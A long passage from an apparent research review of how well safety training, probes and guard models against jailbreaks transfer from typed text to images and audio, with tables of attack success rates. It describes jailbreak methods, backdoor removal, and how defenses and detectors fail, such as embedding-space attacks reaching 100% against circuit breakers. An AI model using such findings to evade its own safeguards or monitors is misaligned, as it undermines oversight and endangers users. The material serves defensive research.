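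Optimized images may land even further away. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that image attacks work mainly through the vision encoder, so the image's vectors already contain the harmful signal when they reach the language model. In a multimodal model, $f$ includes this encoder, so an attacker limited to tiny pixel changes may still be able to change $f(z)$ a lot.

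The distance is also hard to measure when inputs differ in length. The state $f(x)$ has one vector for each position, so a ten-token request and a photo that fills 196 positions produce states of different sizes, and we have to choose which positions to compare before we can subtract one from the other. The same is true of a long document. The comparison works best at a single position near the end of the input, where the model has combined everything before it, but LAT perturbs all the positions of the request.

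Sheshadri and colleagues call the choice of a ball "arguably unnatural", because internal vectors vary much more in some directions than in others. A ball allows equal movement in every direction, so it can be too large in one and too small in another. In an experiment on making a model forget the Harry Potter books, they tried allowing more movement in the directions where the vectors vary more. This removed less of the knowledge but did less damage to general ability. Casper and colleagues had earlier tried a similar adjustment and found no clear difference. They also wrote that the size of the perturbation is hard to interpret or to choose in a principled way, and both groups chose it by trial and error.

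A developer could test the argument by giving a model the same requests in typed, photographed and spoken form, measuring the distances between the model's resulting states, and comparing those distances with $\varepsilon$. Neither group could have done this, because none of their models accepted more than one modality.

### Results against jailbreaks

Sheshadri and colleagues did test jailbreaks, all through text. They started with refusal training, which teaches the model to prefer refusals to harmful answers, and added both LAT and embedding-space adversarial training, a related method that perturbs the input vectors. The table shows their results for Llama-3-8B, with ASR in the upper rows and measures of usefulness in the lower ones.

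| Test | Original model | Refusal training | With embedding training and LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| MMLU (knowledge test) | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| MT-Bench, scaled to 1 | 0.839 | 0.836 | 0.829 |
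| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

AutoPrompt, like GCG, searches for tokens that make a harmful answer more likely. The many-shot attack fills a long prompt with examples of a model complying, and it never succeeded against the LAT model. LAT can therefore protect against long contexts, even though the states they produce are not guaranteed to fall inside the ball.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from LAT, because the Llama-3 experiment had no version with embedding training alone. The researchers did train such a version of Llama-2-7B, but its ASR was already 3.0% for PAIR, 4.3% for prefilling and 1.9% for GCG, which left LAT little to improve. They report that adding LAT gave the best robustness on average.

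The comparison of training compute is clearer. R2D2, the HarmBench team's method for training a model to resist GCG, repeatedly runs GCG's slow token search during training. On Llama-2-7B, it needed 6,558 times as much computation as refusal training, while embedding training with LAT needed nine times as much. R2D2 took about 36 times as many GPU hours as the LAT method. The LAT model did at least as well as the R2D2 model on all but one measure.

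When the model was trained against an untargeted attacker instead of a targeted one, its attack success rate (ASR) was similar or slightly higher in most tests but much higher for prefilling and GCG. However, the untargeted version harmed general performance less.

The success rates depend heavily on the grader. StrongREJECT, the grader used in the table, counted 8.9% of PAIR attacks on the original Llama-3-8B as successful, while the HarmBench classifier counted 54.0%. The methods ranked in roughly the same order under both graders, but the gap rules out any direct comparison with the figures for RR. Sheshadri and colleagues also found working jailbreaks by hand.

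Their experiment on backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a particular trigger sets off, is more relevant to unfamiliar channels. They took five models that gave harmful answers when a prompt contained a secret keyword, and tried to remove this behavior without knowing the keyword. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor one answer over another, had little effect alone. On one model, DPO raised a safety score for answers to prompts with the keyword from −12.9 to −8.7, and adding LAT raised it to 2.7. The gains on the other four models were similar.

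The defender in this experiment knew roughly what harm to expect but not which input would cause it, and a developer who adds a new channel is in much the same position. But the keywords were typed text, and a photo may change the model's state more than a keyword does. In Casper and colleagues' experiments with Llama-2-7B, some configurations of LAT even made a backdoor harder to remove, although the training data did not contain its trigger.

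### Separating harmful states from harmless ones

Later methods changed both how training searches for harmful states and what it does with them. In *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) start from the stronger reading of premise 1. They write that "the representation space symbolizes the same concept under different formats", so they train the representations instead of the outputs.

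Simko and colleagues give harmful states the destination that RR leaves open. If $h$ is the original harmful state, $h'$ the new one and $\bar h'$ the average of the new harmful states in the batch, their loss for harmful examples is

$$\max\big(0,\; d(h',\bar h') - d(h',h) + m\big),$$

where $d$ is a distance and $m$ a required margin. Suppose $h'$ is 2 units from the average and 4 units from its old position, and the margin is 3. The loss is $2-4+3=1$, so training continues. It reaches zero once the new state is at least 3 units closer to the group than to its old position. A matching loss keeps harmless states near their original positions and away from the harmful group.

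They also trained a version with a simulated attacker, as in LAT. A small network at a randomly chosen layer learns to change the vectors so that the model gives harmful answers. The defense is then trained on the resulting states. The table compares these methods with circuit breakers on Llama-3-8B. REINFORCE-GCG is a stronger form of GCG, and each embedding result counts the most harmful of six attempts.

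| Attack and grader | Original | Circuit breakers | Contrastive | Contrastive with attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, HarmBench | 31.3% | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| REINFORCE-GCG, HarmBench | 52.5% | 13.8% | 0.0% | 3.8% |
| Embedding-space, HarmBench | 100% | 90.2% | 65.9% | 75.6% |
| Embedding-space, StrongREJECT | 90.2% | 29.3% | 12.2% | 4.9% |

The two graders give conflicting results on whether the simulated attacker helps. Simko and colleagues explain that the HarmBench classifier often counts an answer as harmful because of how it begins, even if the rest is incoherent. If so, embedding attacks usually get the protected model to start complying but seldom get a useful answer. But the sample is only 41 requests, so the difference between 12.2% and 4.9% is five successes versus two.

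The new method's advantage over the public circuit-breaker model seems to come from its loss rather than its training data, which was more varied and included successful jailbreaks. When the researchers removed the parts of the loss that distinguish it from circuit breaking, the resulting model performed about as well as circuit breakers did. General ability hardly changed. The version with an attacker scored 74.9% on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 75.4% for the original model. Mistral-7B remained more vulnerable than Llama-3-8B.

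Simko and colleagues also tested whether the defense affects the same request similarly in different formats. They translated harmful requests and answers into five languages and randomly changed their capitalization. They measured how far the defense moved the vectors for each altered version, divided that by how far it moved the original's, and took the lowest ratio for each request. If training moves the original by 10 units and a translation by 6, the ratio is 0.6. These lowest ratios averaged 0.63 for circuit breakers and 0.80 for the contrastive method with an attacker, so the newer defense carried over better between formats. All the formats were text. Repeating the measurement on photographed or spoken requests would directly test the shared-representation argument, although moving a vector does not by itself make it safe.

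### Changing how the model reads the request

Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, criticize LAT for relying on balls and circuit breakers for relying on angles between vectors, because neither measure reliably indicates what the model will do. Their method, LIRA, trains the model to represent a disguised harmful request the same way as a plain one it already refuses. During training, they block the weight updates that would come directly from the answer positions, which forces the model to change how it represents the request.

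An adversarial version, AdLIRA, replaces the ball by training the first third of the layers to find new representations that bring the harmful behavior back, and the middle third to neutralize them. This removes the need to choose a radius, but the defense still covers only the representations that gradient descent finds.

Easley and Farquhar tested this on Google's Gemma 2 9B and on Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested Gemma against PEZ, an attack that optimizes up to 60 tokens, with ten tries per request.

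| Defense | Gemma, PEZ | Gemma, embedding-space | Llama, embedding-space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.1% | 95.3% | 93.8% |
| Circuit breakers | 22.2% | 93.7% | 65.6% |
| LIRA | 19.0% | 75.0% | 40.6% |
| AdLIRA | 1.5% | 49.2% | 28.1% |

After AdLIRA training, neither model refused any of the harmless test requests. Gemma's MMLU score fell by 0.2%, while the score of a smaller Gemma with two billion parameters fell by 5.9%. The experiments did not include LAT, so they don't show whether AdLIRA or LAT is stronger.

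The embedding-space figures depend on a restriction on the attacker. The attacker could change every number in the request's input vectors, but the researchers set any gradient entry below a small threshold to zero, which imposes a minimum step size. Without this restriction, they write, embedding-space attacks "essentially always succeed against all methods", including their own. The threshold for the larger Gemma was two millionths, whereas the numbers in two different tokens' vectors nearly always differ by more than 0.025. The restriction may also favor defenses that merely make gradients smaller, since more gradient entries would then be set to zero.

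They had considered limiting how far the attacker could move the vectors instead, but successful attacks barely changed the vectors' length or direction. This is a problem for the ball argument because it means harmful states can lie very close to the centers of the balls, where a search can miss them. The finding concerns input vectors, and small differences there can grow in later layers.

It also makes the attack-surface premise more plausible for images. If these defenses hold only against attackers with coarse control, an attacker could defeat them through a channel that offers finer control than typed text, although the image encoder limits which vectors the attacker can produce.

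LIRA is also at a disadvantage on unfamiliar channels because it works on the representation of the request, which changes most when a request arrives as a photo instead of typed text. RR works on the internal states that produce the answer as well. Easley and Farquhar's better results on text therefore do not imply better protection for images.

### LAT for images and sound

*Adversary-Aware DPO* (Weng, Lou and colleagues, 2025) applied LAT to LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that accepts images. The training data included 200 harmful examples, all with images. Eighty were existing image-text pairs, 80 had generated pictures or pictures of written requests, and 40 paired a text request with a blank image. The data also included 500 ordinary examples to preserve the model's usefulness.

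DPO compares the model in training with a reference copy. Weng and colleagues first trained the reference copy against perturbations, then applied perturbations again while training the model itself. They perturbed the pixels in one version and the same four layers that Sheshadri and colleagues chose in another. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for four kinds of attack and a score for answering ordinary questions about images.

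| Training | Optimized images | Written requests in images | Image-text jailbreaks | Text jailbreaks with an image | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0% | 22.2% | 55.1% | 42.0% | 29.9 |
| Ordinary DPO | 33.0% | 0.7% | 8.8% | 9.6% | 28.9 |
| Pixels, both stages | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 24.2 |
| Internal layers, both stages | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 25.1 |
| Internal layers, second stage only | 31.5% | 1.0% | 23.1% | 14.9% | 28.9 |

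With both stages, perturbing the internal layers protected the model almost as well as perturbing the pixels. LAT did slightly worse than pixel perturbation on the text jailbreaks, even though pixel perturbations do not imitate them. LAT should have had an advantage there if the internal states covered every channel better than any one input could. With the second stage alone, LAT was no better than ordinary DPO against most attacks, and clearly worse against the image-text jailbreaks. Weng and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to artificial patterns in its internal vectors and learned less about natural harmful requests.

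LAT also lowered the score on ordinary questions by about a sixth, compared with a thirtieth for ordinary DPO. The researchers did not train a version on text alone, so the low ASR for images cannot show that LAT extends protection to a channel that was not used in training.

Other defenses train the model directly on adversarial inputs from each channel. *E$^2$AT* (2025) optimizes adversarial images and text together and trains the model on both. This can cover attacks that combine the two, but a developer who adds audio would have to generate audio attacks as well.

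*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) describes defenses for speech models that change internal states while the model is running, without changing its weights. *SPIRIT* (2025), for example, replaces internal vectors that an attack has distorted with vectors from a clean input. It was designed for two open speech models, Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni, and picks out the neurons that react most to adversarial audio. A developer therefore needs examples of audio attacks before using it, which is the requirement that LAT was meant to remove.

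## Whether protection trained on one channel carries to another

Zou and colleagues' circuit breakers and Weng and colleagues' version of LAT both protected models against image attacks, but their training data included image examples. The most direct tests of transfer leave the new channel out of training. These tests use unlearning, which trains a model to stop giving certain answers while preserving its other abilities.

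Unlearning uses a training loss that depends only on the probabilities of output tokens and sets no target for the internal vectors, so it is not a representation-level defense. The experiments therefore test whether changing the language model, which all channels share, protects channels not used in training. Circuit breakers also change the language model, so a failure to transfer here would suggest that their protection might not transfer either. Successful transfer would be encouraging but would not show that circuit breakers do equally well.

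### Unlearning from text alone

Chakraborty and colleagues trained two LLaVA models on harmful requests in text. They updated only the language model and left the image encoder and connector unchanged. For a harmful request $x$ with a harmful answer $y_h$ and a refusal $y_r$, and an ordinary request $x_n$, they minimized

$$-0.5\,\ell(y_h\mid x) \;+\; \ell(y_r\mid x) \;+\; \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid x_n)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x_n)\big).$$

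The loss $\ell$ is large when an answer is unlikely, so the minus sign makes the harmful answer less likely. The second term makes the refusal more likely. On ordinary requests, the last term penalizes any difference between the original model's output probabilities $p_0$ and the new model's $p$.

They then attacked the models with Jailbreak in Pieces and with JailBreakV, a collection of image-text jailbreaks from eight sources. For comparison, they trained other copies on image-text data, either by unlearning or by ordinary fine-tuning on refusals. The table shows ASR for LLaVA-1.5-7B, as judged by the classifier Llama Guard.

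| Training | Jailbreak in Pieces | JailBreakV sample | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7% | 37.5% | – |
| Unlearning, text only | 7.5% | 1.8% | 2.2 hours |
| Unlearning, pictures of written requests | 28.5% | 21.0% | 14.7 hours |
| Fine-tuning, pictures of written requests | 61.1% | 38.2% | 13.7 hours |
| Fine-tuning, varied image-text attacks | 7.9% | 6.8% | 14.3 hours |

Text training alone cut both success rates by at least 90%. The rates for a newer LLaVA built on Mistral-7B fell even more, from 54.9% to 2.1% and from 40.7% to 1.6%. Jailbreak in Pieces is the more informative test because its typed text is harmless and the harmful part arrives through the image. Training on text still stopped most of these attacks.

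The results don't show that text is better training data than images. The image data for unlearning came from FigStep, a small set that contains only pictures of written requests, and Chakraborty and colleagues blame its narrow coverage for the poorer results. Fine-tuning on more varied image-text attacks did nearly as well as text unlearning, and on the JailBreakV sample it produced a lower share of answers without a refusal phrase (0.0% against 5.1%). Chakraborty and colleagues did not try unlearning on the more varied data.

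They suggest that unlearning generalizes because it teaches the model to move away from harmful text even after an answer has begun. In one of their examples, the fine-tuned model continues a harmful answer once it has started, while the unlearned model stops partway and refuses. If this explanation is right, the protection depends on the answer as well as the request, as it may with RR.

However, Chakraborty and colleagues did not optimize new attack images against the retrained model. The images they used, from Jailbreak in Pieces, exploit the public image encoder.

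### Both directions, with three kinds of connector

Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *One Modality to Forget Them All* and added the reverse, training on image attacks and testing on typed requests. They used the same loss and one model for each connector design: LLaVA-1.5 with a projection network, InstructBLIP with a Q-Former, and IDEFICS with cross-attention layers like Flamingo's. All three are open models from 2023 with seven to nine billion parameters.

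The cross-modality test used 500 FigStep images for the models trained on text and 72 typed requests for those trained on images. The requests covered 12 subjects that also appeared in the image training data, with six phrasings per subject that ranged from direct questions to academic and fictional framings.

The researchers reported two measures. An answer counts as "not refused" if it contains none of 28 refusal phrases, and as "judged harmful" if Llama Guard 4 classifies it as unsafe. The first measure also counts nonsense that doesn't help an attacker, such as when LLaVA, after training, sometimes repeated the question or "I don't know" many times. The table shows both measures before and after unlearning.

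| Model | Text to images: not refused | Text to images: judged harmful | Images to text: not refused | Images to text: judged harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 85.6% → 0.9% | 33.8% → 0.4% | 73.6% → 40.3% | 36.1% → 13.9% |
| InstructBLIP | 96.6% → 4.4% | 12.4% → 0.0% | 95.2% → 3.1% | 15.3% → 2.8% |
| IDEFICS | 92.6% → 0.0% | 0.3% → 0.0% | 100% → 31.9% | 31.9% → 9.7% |

Protection learned from text carried over to the FigStep images in all three models. The fall in harmful answers is evidence of this only for LLaVA and InstructBLIP, because IDEFICS almost never gave harmful answers to these images before the training. IDEFICS did refuse much more often after the training.

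Protection learned from images carried over to text less completely. The images-to-text rates correspond to ten, two and seven harmful answers out of 72 for LLaVA, InstructBLIP and IDEFICS, down from 26, 11 and 23 before unlearning. Harmful answers therefore fell by more than half in every model, although none had seen a harmful typed request during this training.

Balaji and colleagues attribute the differences between models to their connectors. In their account, InstructBLIP's narrow bottleneck ties images closely to text, so a change learned from one affects the other. LLaVA places image vectors beside word vectors and can learn to process them separately. IDEFICS connects the modalities in many layers, so the effect of training is spread across them and each layer changes only slightly.

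This is plausible, but three models can't establish it, because they also differ in their image encoders and training data. The results may vary a lot from run to run. The researchers retrained IDEFICS on images for a later experiment, with what should have been the same settings, and its rate of harmful answers to typed requests was 1.4% instead of 9.7%. At 1.4%, IDEFICS would rank ahead of InstructBLIP.

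### More varied pictures of text

FigStep's images all look much alike, so Balaji and colleagues made a more varied set to test the models that had unlearned from text. The set contained 90 images of written requests in 11 styles, including role-play, partly disguised spelling, encoded text and languages other than English. The requests covered the same subjects as the text training data.

LLaVA, InstructBLIP and IDEFICS failed to refuse 69.2%, 57.7% and 64.4% of these images, and the judge found 16.3%, 19.2% and 39.4% of the answers harmful. (These percentages all correspond to whole numbers of answers out of 104, not 90, so the set may have been slightly larger than stated.)

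The rates of judged harm are a better guide than the first three figures, and they are still far above the 0.4% or less that the same models showed on FigStep. Balaji and colleagues overstate the first three figures by describing them as the share of unlearned behavior that attackers can recover. Those figures include nonsense answers, and there is no comparison with the original models on the same images.

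It is less clear that the image channel caused the difference. Role-play and encoded text can also get past safety training when an attacker types them, so some of the failures may come from the style of the request. Testing typed versions of these requests on the retrained models would have separated the two explanations, but the researchers did not do this.

The paper's main conclusion, that protection carries over better from text to images than from images to text, depends on how varied the test is. It holds for FigStep, but all three text-trained models gave harmful answers to the varied images more often than the image-trained models did to typed requests. The rates were 16.3% and 13.9% for LLaVA, and the gaps were much wider for the other two models.

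### Which part of the model carries the protection

Balaji and colleagues repeated the image unlearning while updating only selected parts of each model, to find out which parts training has to change. The table shows how often the judge then found the models' answers to typed requests harmful.

| Part updated | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP | IDEFICS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.1% | 15.3% | 31.9% |
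| Image encoder | 36.1% | 16.7% | 31.9% |
| Connector | 36.1% | 27.8% | 31.9% |
| Language model | 16.7% | 2.8% | 1.4% |
| Connector and language model | 11.1% | 31.9% | 18.1% |

Only changes to the language model protected the text channel. Changes to the image encoder could hardly have done so, since typed requests never pass through it. Training the language model on image examples can also protect against typed requests, which directly supports the idea of a shared component.

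Compared with updating the language model alone, updating the connector as well helped LLaVA but made the other two models worse. According to the paper's text, the two approaches gave identical results for InstructBLIP, but its table shows 2.8% for one and 31.9% for the other.

Another analysis measured how much unlearning had changed the internal vectors. Suppose $X$ holds the original model's vectors for a set of inputs at some layer, with one row per input, and $Y$ holds the retrained model's vectors for the same inputs. After centering each column, linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares them as

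$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}.$$

A score of 1 means training left the inputs arranged the same way relative to one another, and lower scores mean it rearranged them. Scores stayed near 1 through the early and middle layers and fell in the last layers, most sharply for harmful inputs in the modality used for training.

In five of the six combinations of model and direction, protection carried over better when the vectors for the other modality had changed more. The exception was LLaVA trained on text, whose rate of failing to refuse FigStep images fell from 86% to 1% even though its vectors for harmful images had a CKA score of 0.95. Balaji and colleagues conclude that training moved the boundary at which the model refuses and left its representation of the images nearly unchanged.

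This fits the part of premise 2 that is true by construction, which is that a change to the output layer affects every channel because all channels share it. It gives little support to the idea that one defense can reshape the internal states for every channel. But a score of 0.95 is still compatible with a small change in an important direction, and in the steering experiments on Qwen3-VL-8B, a single direction had a large effect on refusal.

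### A repair that needs examples from the other channel

Balaji and colleagues tried to improve transfer with CrossInf, a method that restricts unlearning to the parts of the language model that matter most for the other channel. They divide the model into blocks, each a single component of a layer. For every block, they estimate how strongly an update on the training examples would affect the model's behavior on a small probe set from the other channel. They then update the highest-ranked 10% to 50% of blocks and freeze the rest.

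For models trained on images, the rate of harmful answers to typed requests fell from 13.9% to 1.4% for LLaVA and to zero for the other two. But LLaVA's rate of failing to refuse rose from 40.3% to 43.1%, which the researchers attribute to its tendency to produce repetitive nonsense.

The gains on the varied typographic images depend on the measure. The judge found no harmful answers in the settings the researchers selected, but failures to refuse varied widely with the share of blocks they updated. The next table compares the share they chose for the main experiments with the best share for these images.

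| Model | Ordinary unlearning, not refused | CrossInf, main setting | CrossInf, best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69.2% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| InstructBLIP | 57.7% | 63.5% | 13.5% |
| IDEFICS | 64.4% | 22.1% | 3.8% |

The paper emphasizes the best settings, but a developer would have to choose a setting before knowing which attacks to expect. With the main setting, InstructBLIP refused fewer of these images than it did after ordinary unlearning.

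CrossInf's probe set also weakens the claim that protection transfers. The model never trains on this set, but the set determines which blocks to train, so the developer must know about the new channel and have harmful examples from it. The experiments used about 50 such examples, compared with 1,500 in the main training set. Adding a channel would therefore take little data, but the developer would have to do it for every new channel.

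### Harmful answers that the judge missed

Three people also labeled samples of the models' answers without knowing which model produced them. By their labels, unlearning reduced the share of harmful answers by 36 percentage points, so the protection is real. But Llama Guard missed 49% of the answers they considered harmful, and 74% of those from models after unlearning. Retrained models often complied only in part, and Llama Guard tended to rate such answers as safe.

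If a judge detects only about a quarter of harmful answers and has few false positives, a reported rate of 4% corresponds to a true rate of about 15%. The correction for any one test could be larger or smaller, because the human sample was small and mixed answers from several tests. But the error is largest in the "after" figures, so every defense in these experiments looks better than it is. CrossInf's zeros are especially uncertain. The share of answers not refused gives a rough upper estimate of the true rate.

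Chakraborty and colleagues used an earlier version of Llama Guard, but they observed the opposite error: it marked harmless answers as harmful. Their human evaluation also favored text unlearning.

### Why newer models protect some images and not others

Results from three 2023 models are weak evidence of how protection carries over in current ones. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied ten newer open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. The researchers looked for neurons (their term for individual numbers inside a model) that cause each model to refuse, rather than training a defense. To test a neuron, they fixed it at its average value for safe requests and measured whether the model became less likely to refuse harmful requests.

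A search using typed requests found 48 to 130 such neurons per model, less than 0.01% of the total. Holding them at their safe values lowered refusal rates on similar requests by 9 to 33 percentage points. The same search using harmful images found at most nine neurons, and disabling those had little effect. Disabling the neurons found with typed requests reduced refusals whatever image accompanied the request.

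These models therefore have a shared route to refusal, which runs mainly through neurons that respond to text. Images trigger it more reliably when they contain a harmful request in writing than when they depict something harmful. Li and colleagues paired both kinds of image with the same neutral question, which asked for the steps of the activity shown. The models refused between 10% and 93% of the time when the image depicted something harmful, and between 62% and 100% when it contained a written request. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking had the largest gap, refusing 10.4% of the time for depictions and 61.7% for written requests, while Gemma-4-31B refused 89.1% and 99.5% of the time.

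Pictures of text may therefore be the easiest images to protect against with text-based training, because reading the words triggers some of the model's text safeguards. If so, Balaji and colleagues' success on FigStep probably overstates how well unlearning from text would protect against harmful photographs. However, the photographs could be less explicit than the written requests, so a missing refusal is not always a failure of protection.

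Li and colleagues also found that about five directions in the vector space captured text safety, while visual safety needed at least 50. A defense that learns a few directions from text examples could therefore miss much of what makes an image harmful. The gap appeared even in models released as natively multimodal.

An earlier paper, *Security Tensors as a Cross-Modal Bridge* (2025), compared Llama-3.2-11B-Vision's vectors for pairs of requests, layer by layer. The vectors for harmful and harmless typed requests diverged between about layers 9 and 20, but those for harmful and harmless images did not. This fits the steering results of Xiao and colleagues, in which images often failed to trigger a safety signal that later layers could have acted on.

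*Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) tested a much weaker form of protection, written safety guidance, on models that reason in text before answering. With the guidance in place, moving 100 harmful requests from text into images raised the attack success rate from 0% to 51.5% for LLaVA-CoT, from 25.3% to 39.2% for R1-OneVision and from 2.0% to 21.0% for MiMo-VL-7B-RL. Guidance changes only the input, so these results don't evaluate training methods, but they show that the gap between text and image requests persists in reasoning models.

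### Removing the image half of a defense

The results on unlearning and guidance don't show how well a true representation-level defense would transfer. *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models* (2026) comes closer to answering this. Its defense, CARE, adjusts the model's internal vectors using two sets of directions, one for text and one for images. The researchers removed each set in turn and attacked the model with only the other set in use.

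| Model and attack | Full defense | Without image directions | Without text directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, optimized images | 4.6% | 46.1% | – |
| LLaVA-OneVision, optimized images | 14.8% | 45.7% | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL, language-based jailbreaks | 6.6% | – | 14.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, language-based jailbreaks | 7.0% | – | 15.3% |

On Qwen2.5-VL, CARE let through ten times as many optimized images with the text directions alone as with the full defense. Zou and colleagues' circuit-breaker experiment did not include this comparison. CARE differs from RR, which might transfer better because it also trains on the states behind harmful answers. But the result is strong evidence against assuming that directions learned from text will protect against optimized images.

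### Detectors that look for signs of refusal

Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HiddenDetect*, built a detector of harmful requests that requires no training. At each layer, they multiply the vector at the last input position by the model's output matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. They then compare these scores $h_l$ with a vector $r$ that has a 1 for each refusal-related token, such as "sorry" or "illegal", and a 0 elsewhere:

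$$F_l = \frac{h_l\cdot r}{\lVert h_l\rVert\,\lVert r\rVert}.$$

The detector combines $F_l$ over the layers that best distinguish harmful from harmless requests and flags the input if the total exceeds a threshold. The researchers measured its accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

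| Model | FigStep requests, typed | FigStep requests, as images |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.976 | 0.846 |
| CogVLM | 0.962 | 0.823 |
| Qwen-VL | 0.866 | 0.764 |

The detector worked on both channels but scored 0.10 to 0.14 lower when the requests arrived as images. The two tests used different harmless examples, which may explain some of the difference. Jiang and colleagues also found that when a jailbreak used generated images, signs of refusal were weaker and appeared in later layers.

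The choice of layers mattered much more for images than for text. In a separate test on a single model, using every layer instead of the selected ones lowered the AUROC from 0.925 to 0.861 for typed requests and from 0.830 to 0.640 for images. The researchers had selected the layers using a few examples that included images, and had collected the refusal tokens from answers to image-text prompts. HiddenDetect therefore shows that one detector can serve two channels when its designers have examples from both, but not that they could have built it from text alone.

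### Leaving a modality out of a guard model

Two unrelated systems from 2025 are called OmniGuard. The earlier one, described in *OMNIGUARD* (2025), closely follows the shared-representation argument. The method finds internal representations that are similar across languages and modalities, then trains a classifier on them to detect harmful requests. *OMNIGUARD* reports accurate detection in images, audio and text, including text in rare languages and ciphers. The tests used fixed collections of requests, and the paper acknowledges that the method works only if the model has such representations.

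The later system is a separate guard model that checks content for another model. In *OMNIGUARD*, Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained it from Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model that accepts text, images, video and audio, using more than 210,000 labeled examples. It doesn't read the protected model's activations, but its designers ran a test that most defenses lack. They trained four more versions, each without one modality, and tested each on the modality left out of its training.

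They scored the results by F1, which combines missed harm and false alarms into one number up to 100. They reported an average of 81.8 for modalities included in training and 79.4 for those left out. The four individual scores in their table average 77.5 and 75.8 instead, but the loss is about two points either way. The version trained without images scored 76.8 on images, compared with 78.3 for versions trained with them and 56.3 for Qwen2.5-Omni before any of this training.

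Audio was an exception, since the guard scored slightly higher when trained without audio (65.1) than with it (64.6). Zhu and colleagues trace this to a test set of written requests converted to speech. Versions trained without text did worse on it, even though they had trained on audio. Training on a harmful sentence in writing evidently helped the guard recognize the same sentence when spoken.

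This is the best evidence that a guard can recognize harm in a modality missing from its training, but the training made the test easier. Each version still trained on three modalities, and video frames resemble images, so a guard trained without images had still learned from similar input. The tests also used existing collections, with no attacker searching for inputs that the guard would misclassify.

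### Probes in deployed systems

Commercial systems now use harmfulness probes like those Zou and colleagues tested. Google DeepMind's researchers describe theirs in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained probes on typed requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect help with cyberattacks, then tested them on other kinds of text. The hardest change was from short training prompts to longer test prompts, some of which surrounded the request with entire code repositories.

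A linear probe that averaged its score over all tokens missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of long ones. A more elaborate probe, which learned how much weight to give each token, still missed 87.9% of the long ones. An example with invented numbers shows why the linear probe failed. If a harmful request has 100 tokens that each score 5, its average is 5. Adding 900,000 tokens of ordinary code that each score −1 lowers the average to −0.999.

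The selected probe solved most of this problem without any long training examples. It averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average, so surrounding text can't dilute the signal, and it missed only 3.0% of long attacks. The vectors for the harmful request must have remained recognizable in the long prompt, and the earlier probes lost the signal when they combined the scores. Some failures of transfer may therefore come from how a detector reads the vectors, which its designers can fix, and not from the vectors themselves.

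The same probe handled changes in wording less well. It missed 8.6% of ordinary short attacks, but 42.5% of those that another model had rewritten as part of a story and 26.3% of attacks spread over several turns. More sensitive probes missed fewer attacks but raised many more false alarms. One caught nearly 95% of the multi-turn attacks but also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

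Anthropic's system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, uses a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to screen every exchange for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When the probe's score is high enough, which happened in about 5.5% of traffic, a separate language model also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the system would have refused 0.05% of requests.

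People hired to break the system, which combined a probe with a separate classifier, spent about 1,700 hours on some 198,000 attempts. They found one serious weakness but no single method that got detailed answers to all eight target questions. This is a tougher test than a fixed set of jailbreaks because the attackers could adjust to the system's responses. How much the probe contributed is unclear because the attackers faced the combined system. On recorded attacks, the probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes, and combining them worked better than using either alone.

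Google's researchers likewise got their best results by sending uncertain cases to a full language model. Both companies use a probe as a first check that takes little compute, and a second system to catch what the probe misses. Neither paper reports separate results for images or audio, so there is no public measurement of whether a deployed probe trained on typed requests would catch the same requests in a photo or a recording.

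## Attacks that defeat these defenses through text or its embeddings

Two premises of the shared-representation argument can be tested with text alone. If harmful output always requires recognizable internal states (premise 2), and a defense can cover every such state that attackers can reach (premise 3), then a good representation-level defense should withstand attacks on a model that accepts only typed text. Since mid-2024, researchers have repeatedly defeated circuit breakers on text-only models, and one group has defeated LAT. Most of these experiments used defended versions of Llama-3-8B, so the success rates mostly describe a small model from 2024.

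### Attacks that set the input vectors

Zou and colleagues called the embedding-space attack, which requires access to the model's weights, an "unrealistically strong threat model". In their tests, it succeeded against RR 15.7% of the time on Mistral-7B and 9.6% on Llama-3-8B.

Schwinn and Geisler doubted these figures because, in other fields, unrestricted attacks on continuous inputs should always succeed. They made three small changes to the attack without tuning its settings. The first two raised the success rates to 57.2% and 51.7%. The third raised both to 100% by collecting 20 answers per request and counting the request as a success if any answer was harmful. Errors by the automated judge don't explain the result. They checked 20 answers that the judge had labeled harmful and found one mistake, but other answers to that request were harmful. Of 20 answers labeled harmless, three were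 harmful.

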